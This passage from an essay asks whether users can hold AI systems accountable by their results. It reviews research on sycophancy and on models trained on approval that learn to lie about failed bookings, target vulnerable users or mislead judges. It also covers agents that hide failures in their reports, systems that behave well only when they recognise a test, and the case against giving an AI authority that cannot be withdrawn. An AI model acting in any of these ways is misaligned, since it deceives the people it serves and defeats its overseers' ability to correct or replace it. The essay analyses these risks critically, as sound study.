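OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, although none used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

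Aristotle's objector could say this case favours the experts, since they had noticed something that the users missed. But they couldn't say what it was, and an outsider would have found it hard to tell their unease from a difference in taste. Users also seem to have helped expose the fault. OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching how people used the model and what feedback they gave, though it doesn't say how much of the evidence came from users. Flattery may be easier to recognise in somebody else's conversation than in one's own, which would explain why a small test missed a fault that became clear after a wide release.

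OpenAI still considers ratings useful and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints may well be more informative than praise, as Dewey's comparison with the pinching shoe suggests. A user who gives a thumbs-down has found a fault, but a thumbs-up may be for a good answer or merely an agreeable one. After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a release if testers found bad behaviour, even when users liked it. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

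### Approval and harm in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* examines how often conversations with an AI assistant leave people less able to run their own lives. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The paper calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs about it are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values.

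One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure him into judging that jobs matter more than wildlife, when he doesn't really think so. Or it might write a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these three effects. They used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting him. Moderate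 or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers then examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three effects got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

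In some of the rated conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. Users' approval was still above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average when they had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values. Some users in the second group told Claude "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had written for them.

People marked Claude down for harm they had noticed, but this seems to give the user argument only limited support. The researchers recognised many of these cases by the users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. People who acted against their values and never realised it would not have shown up. The result for false beliefs is harder to explain away. A man who wrongly believes that his family is spying on him will think an assistant that agrees with him is perceptive, and he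 may not discover his mistake by living with the belief.

Sharma and colleagues offer other explanations for the high ratings. Perhaps people like to defer to others, and would still like it on reflection. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

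The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell how much each of several possible causes contributed. Users may have grown more comfortable talking about their troubles, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have declined as Claude made fewer of them, which would leave the troubling conversations as a larger share of the total.

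High ratings for risky conversations don't necessarily produce a risky assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model had not fully learned the users' apparent preference for such answers, but it had not learned to counteract that preference either.

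### Rating the chatbot after the purchase

If people rate an answer too soon, developers could ask them to rate it again later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this in a simulated shop. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them.

A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

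A language model played the customers. In one version, they compared two conversations with the chatbot right after deciding. In the other, they first found out whether the product they had bought met their requirement. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on both kinds of feedback, using two common methods. PPO trains a reward model and repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to score better on it, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The table gives average results for one model, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

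| Training method | When customers gave feedback | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Their customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training with PPO did more harm than training with DPO, but delaying the feedback fixed most of the problem with both methods.

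Liang and colleagues then tried two chatbots on 200 real people. Both were trained with DPO, the first on immediate feedback and the second with hindsight. People initially rated them almost equally, at an average of 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. After buyers learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The researchers also measured regret by asking buyers whether they wanted to return the product. The rate of regret was 64 percent for the first chatbot and 23 percent for the second.

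People's immediate ratings of the second chatbot, but not of the first, also rose and fell with how well they had actually done. So whether users judged well depended partly on whether the chatbot had told them the truth. Aristotle's guest has an easier task than these users, because a fish can't make claims about its own freshness.

A language model simulated the outcomes in this training. It predicted what would follow from the customer's decision without seeing what the chatbot had said about the products, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes. The predictions didn't have to be very good. When the small model being trained also supplied them, the PPO chatbot's average benefit was still 0.12.

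But simulated hindsight can supply only consequences that a person or model can already predict. It works well for a television with a fixed list of features. In 1926 it could not have predicted the effects of leaded petrol on children, because nobody knew enough to include them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Their human study also gave non-buyers no feedback, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a suitable product would never have found out.

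Their mathematical argument has a similar limit. It shows that feedback approaches a perfect judgment as the rater sees further ahead, if later results count for steadily less. If each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before, the first ten periods contain about 65 percent of the total weight and the first fifty contain over 99 percent. A rater who has seen fifty periods can ignore the rest. That is reasonable for a television, but it would also mean ignoring a disaster in the fifty-first period unless the disaster were very large.

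### Can training teach an assistant to fool its judges?

Two studies from 2024 suggested that training on approval could encourage worse behaviour than flattery. In one of them, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the training, people approved of the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one of the two story experiments, and from 30 to 48 percent in the programming experiment. The model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

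*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults that Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found when they later examined the study's code. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. The training had also cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, so it could improve in those cases only by sounding right.

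Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and the full stories. This time, training towards predicted approval raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is some of the better evidence that approval can track quality. The reward model had learned from human preferences, and once it had the relevant text, training the assistant to score higher with it made the assistant more truthful. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't ask people to judge the new answers. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The earlier study still shows that a persuasive model can fool careful people, but it gives much less evidence about how often normal training produces one.

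Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. One task was to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task the model played a therapist, and a few users would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users would do so, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

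Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped somewhat, but the filter sometimes led to subtler manipulation, and the safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests more than its behaviour. All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such advice.

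It does point to a weakness in the user argument that the dinner party example doesn't show. Guests who share a dish can compare opinions, but each user of an assistant gets a different answer, so the other 98 percent could truthfully report that the therapist was excellent.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that approval and misleading language can rise together. It measured four kinds of such language, including empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect score to more than 80 percent, while all four kinds became more common in a simulated marketplace. Together with the corrected story experiment, this suggests that much depends on whether the judge can check what the assistant says. The judge of a story could check it once the text was complete, but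 a shopper may have to take the chatbot's word for a television's resolution.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also misjudge an AI tool that isn't designed to please them, because they don't know how they would have managed without it. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) contrasts these real tasks with the artificial exercises in many earlier studies.

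Programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They thought AI had made them roughly 20 percent faster, which overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. They were experts and had done the work themselves, but they had never done the same task both with and without AI. Voters have the same difficulty when they compare a government with the one they didn't elect.

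The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

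Programmers who gave up paid work rather than work without AI were also, in a sense, rating the tools, and at a higher cost than pressing a button. Their choice shows how much they valued the tools, but not how much time the tools saved. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People may prefer to work with AI even when it is no faster.

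In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent said it had tripled their speed, but the median estimates of how much more valuable it had made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The answers can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even if the project doesn't need one.

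METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. The researchers could inspect public work by two of the seven and concluded that both had exaggerated.

The programmers still seem to have had some idea of where AI would help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second experiment and estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6 percent on average. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial saving before they knew whether they could use AI. Knowing where AI helps most is useful to a programmer deciding which tasks to hand over, but an employer deciding whether the tools are worth their price also needs to know how much time they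 save.

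## Could non-experts hold a powerful AI to account by its results?

An employer who decides that an AI tool isn't worth its price can cancel the subscription. A city that lets an AI system award benefits or run the power grid has more at stake, and its citizens will probably understand the system even less than Solon's day-labourers understood government. The people who build such systems can't fully explain them either. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that developers often find improvements to a model by trial and error, without knowing why they work. This weakens the objection Aristotle considers, that doctors should answer to other doctors, because nobody yet understands these systems as well as doctors understand medicine.

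### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. London thinks an opaque AI system that reads scans should be judged the same way, by whether it does better than the alternatives. More patients would die if doctors rejected it for a simpler, less accurate system.

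Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers presumably had reasons to expect each of them to work. London finds support in Aristotle, who says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it is sometimes enough to establish that a thing is so without explaining why.

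This is a strong case for judging by results, but it doesn't show that users can judge the results themselves. Someone with a headache can tell that aspirin has relieved it. But somebody has to follow thousands of patients to learn whether a system misses tumours. A single patient can't tell whether their own scan was read correctly, which makes the reading a credence good. London relies on clinical trials, so his non-experts must trust the people who run them. Those people are experts in measuring results, but they needn't understand the system or work for the company that sells it.

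A trial also shows only how well a system does the task it was tested on. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. Some researchers concluded that doctors need systems whose workings they can inspect. London replies that the network had learned to predict who dies under normal care, and nobody had tested whether it could identify who needs care most. He wants regulators to approve each system for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and to keep checking it afterwards.

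Other critics say patients may do better under a less accurate system that their doctors understand, perhaps because doctors make poor use of advice they can't understand. They may be right, but this is a claim about results, so the trials London asks for, which measure how patients fare, could settle it.

### Can a good record justify trust?

Philosophers call London's kind of position, applied to belief in general, reliabilism: the view that people can be justified in believing something because it came from a reliable source, even if they can't explain how the source works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations that nobody could follow step by step, and called their view computational reliabilism. They gave four grounds for trusting a simulation: tests of the program, checks that its results are robust, its history of successes and failures,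 and the knowledge of experts. Users could contribute to the history of successes and failures, but the other three grounds need specialists.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and explains why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network sorted criminals from non-criminals correctly about 95 percent of the time. Durán argues that this result doesn't justify believing that a man is a criminal, because nothing known about crime connects it to facial features such as the curve of a mouth. He thinks an algorithm is trustworthy only if it is based on sound science and a competent community has examined it.

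London could reach the same verdict without asking how faces relate to crime. The network had learned to match labels in one collection of photographs, and nobody had tested whether it could recognise criminals anywhere else. Durán's demand is harder for a layman to apply, because it takes an expert to say whether the science is sound. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma report that their commentators' most prominent worry was whether reliabilism can replace transparency.

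The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected instead that a success rate treats all errors alike, however serious. A face-recognition program might identify hundreds of suspects correctly and then place an innocent man at the scene of a murder. Its success rate would hardly change, but Humphreys thinks we should stop calling it reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers that this depends on what caused the error. If the program repeats the mistake when run again under similar conditions, the fault is almost certainly systematic, and investigators should ask which of their reasons for trusting the program was wrong or missing. If the mistake doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck.

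Users can contribute to such an inquiry by reporting mistakes. In one of Durán's examples, an American system for spotting drug misuse wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. She didn't need to know anything about algorithms to see that it was wrong about her, and without complaints like hers the designers might never have thought about pets.

Rare errors are harder for users to discover. If a system makes a serious error in 0.3 percent of its decisions, it still has about a 5 percent chance of making 1,000 decisions without one. A city that trusted this clean record and let the system make a million decisions could expect about 3,000 serious errors.

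### Good decisions and the right to make them

Lazar thinks even excellent results can't justify governing people with opaque AI systems. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people use these systems for good ends. But citizens must also be able to work out whether those who rule them have proper authority and use it legitimately, and they can't do that unless somebody explains the decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related point about public acceptance. Social media companies made it far easier for people to publish and organise, but much of the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech.

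London and Lazar can both be right, because they have different cases in mind. A patient can usually refuse a scan or ask for a second doctor, but a citizen can't refuse to be governed. But explanations also matter for judging results. A woman who has lost her benefits doesn't know from the loss alone whether the decision was a mistake. If the office tells her that the system counted income from a job she left last year, she can see that the decision was wrong.

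Abiri suggests publishing the principles a system is meant to follow, sending people a short letter giving the reasons for any decision with serious consequences, and giving them a way to have the decision reviewed. He doesn't ask for an explanation of every calculation. These measures would let citizens report more of what they know, though the letter is useful only if it gives the real reasons for the decision.

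### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, people can now check an AI's work without trusting the AI by using a program such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Writing proofs in the necessary detail used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that one famous proof about packing spheres took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

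On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, some of them with Lean proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson noted the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the conjecture and could not read the paper without AI help. The following month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version ran to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

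Checking proofs with Lean is one of the best cases for judging a product without understanding its maker. A bad proof can't pass through luck or flattery, and the check happens before anyone relies on the theorem. The check is also worth having, because a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which came with Lean code.

But somebody still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the program, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also lets *a*, *b* and *c* be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0 + 0 = 0. Lean would reject any proof of it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that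 makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1, there would be no cases to check, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a statement that looked like Fermat's.

An expert can usually catch such slips in a short statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure what the Lean statement means, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

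A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. The theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who wants to build on the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, points out that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such results, but doesn't count himself as knowing them until he has studied them. He is right that this is an appeal to authority, and Lean has had at least one fault. But Lean is a better authority than the AI that wrote the proof, because anyone can inspect Lean and it applies the same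 rules to every proof. The expert's remaining job is also much smaller. Someone who wanted the theorem has to read the statement and say whether it is what she asked for, much as Plato's flute-player tells the maker what a flute should do.

Few public decisions can be checked this way. A city could ask for a proof that a computer program never pays the same benefit twice, but nobody can define good government in Lean, and citizens would disagree about any definition someone proposed.

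### What the finished work leaves out

AI systems increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves and handing over the result. A user who judges only the result may not know about choices that shaped it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that scores test answers. The user's instructions count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, but an agent might write code that also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The scores would look normal but would no longer measure exact matches.

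Sun and colleagues made 500 such changes to working software, keeping only changes that broke the written instructions while the software still passed all its existing tests. They also collected 100 real sessions with coding agents, most or all of which included a choice that a user later objected to, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They then asked eight AI models to find the choices that a user would want to check. In the real sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, even with a tool that organised the evidence for it.

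The users in those sessions did eventually notice something wrong, which gives the user argument some support. But the researchers could include only choices that somebody had complained about, and an agent's worst choices may be ones that no user ever discovered.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a longer task, in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that language models work with. No reader of the finished paper could have guessed how the agents had spent their effort. The record of their work showed much routine work and manuscript writing, but little sign of sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. A polished manuscript can also hide worse faults, such as invented data.

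Relying instead on the agent's own account of what it did is unsafe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that agents' reports can conceal failures, and that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A customer who has only the report can't judge the result directly, as Aristotle's dinner guest does by eating the meal.

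People who supervise agents may also get worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and experienced programmers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Those programmers would have missed every change that Sun and colleagues made. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave work to a machine lose the skills they need to judge that work. Mitchell and colleagues call some of the evidence early, and much of the rest comes from older kinds of automation, so nobody knows how fast this happens with AI agents. If they are right, Aristotle's guest has an advantage over these users, because eating other people's cooking doesn't dull his taste.

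### When the system can recognise a test

An AI system may behave well because it has recognised a test, just as a restaurant that knows when the inspector is coming can clean the kitchen the day before. If a new model misbehaves less in tests than an older one, it may really have improved, or it may just be better at recognising tests. The final score can't show which, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that it can also hide attempts to game the evaluation.

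Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is trustworthy and a 50% chance that it misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. A trustworthy system passes every test, and an untrustworthy one passes only the tests it recognises. The table shows how confident evaluators can be that a system is trustworthy after it has passed all their tests.

| Share of tests an untrustworthy system recognises | After 1 test | After 10 tests | After 30 tests |
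|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 53% | 74% | 96% |
| 99% | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the system always recognises a test, no amount of testing helps. The other rows are probably too optimistic, because they assume the tests are independent, but a system that recognises one test will often recognise others like it.

Ordinary users have an advantage over evaluators because they aren't testing the system. A system that behaves well only for evaluators will behave badly with users, and some of them may notice. But its worst misconduct might occur only when it has a rare opportunity, such as access to a bank's payment system, that few users would give it.

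### An AI that nobody can switch off

Accountability requires a sanction as well as a verdict. When people can switch off or replace an AI system, even a rough verdict is useful, because they can use it to stop the harm. The threat of losing customers also gives the developer a reason to do better, whether or not it affects the system itself.

If people have given an AI authority that they can't withdraw, they can't enforce their verdict on its results, however accurate it is. They would be like a guest who knows the food is bad but has to eat it every night for life. In the earlier example of the ten-year policy, judging quickly and accurately likewise didn't help a city that couldn't drop a bad policy.

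People can lose the ability to take back authority from an AI without anyone deciding that they should. A city may still have the legal right to switch off the system that runs its hospitals long after everyone who could run them without it has retired. Some of the programmers METR studied gave up paid work rather than do it without AI, though they had been using these tools for only a few years.

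Someone could still argue that good enough results would justify a permanent grant of power. An AI that people can switch off is subject to whoever controls the switch, who might be a dishonest minister or a panicked majority. Maskin and Tirole saw a case for shielding officials from removal by voters when results are slow to appear and the public knows little, and an AI that has made excellent decisions for decades might seem ideal for such a position. It could also keep promises to future generations that no elected government can make binding. Aristotle's godlike men, if there were any, would have had a similar claim to rule permanently.

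The best reply is that past results don't show how an AI would use new powers. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused software from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket flew differently, and its sideways speed produced a number too large for the software to store. Similarly, if an AI has governed well while people could remove it, its record doesn't show how it would behave once they couldn't. It may have behaved well only because it knew it could be replaced. People can't test this in a trial they can end, because an AI that they can still remove doesn't have permanent power.

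Making the grant permanent also has to add value of its own, because a revocable AI can provide most of the same benefits. Suppose permanence adds 5 to the value of a good system, by protecting it from interference, but subtracts 1,000 if the system turns out to be bad. A city should then make the grant permanent only if it is more than 99.5 percent sure that the system is good. If a bad system could recognise nine tests in ten, thirty clean tests would leave the city only 96 percent sure.

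The comparison with judges doesn't support the argument, because judges whom voters can't remove still retire and die, and legislatures can change the laws they apply. Someone could misuse the switch, but a city can reduce that danger by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone uses it, and the authority would still be revocable.

### Records, evaluators and small steps

Citizens can judge an AI better if they have records of its work as well as its results. Such records help most with long tasks. The software that Pilditch and colleagues built divides an agent's work into phases, labels each one, and links every label to the passage it came from, so a reviewer can check it. However, AI models supply many of the labels, and several models can agree and all be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues warn that careless use of such tools could replace "unread transcripts with unverifiable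 claims". A record can also leave things out, so someone other than the agent should keep it.

Few citizens will read millions of tokens, so they need independent evaluators, as Athenian jurors needed auditors. The evaluators should not depend on the developer for their income. Research on leaded petrol long depended on the companies that profited from it. Evaluators should also measure results themselves instead of relying on an agent's report, and compare how a system behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use. Users can help with this comparison by reporting what happened to them, which is more useful to an evaluator than a thumbs-up given in the first few seconds.

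A city can also extend a system's authority in stages. London's proposal to approve medical AI one task at a time takes this approach. A system might begin by recommending which benefit claims to approve, then decide small claims that people can appeal, and take on larger ones only after evaluators have checked how the earlier decisions turned out. Each new power would need its own trial, and the city would have to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

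This keeps most mistakes small enough to correct. But each stage is evidence about the next only if the two are alike, and the step from authority people can withdraw to authority they can't is unlike all the steps before it.
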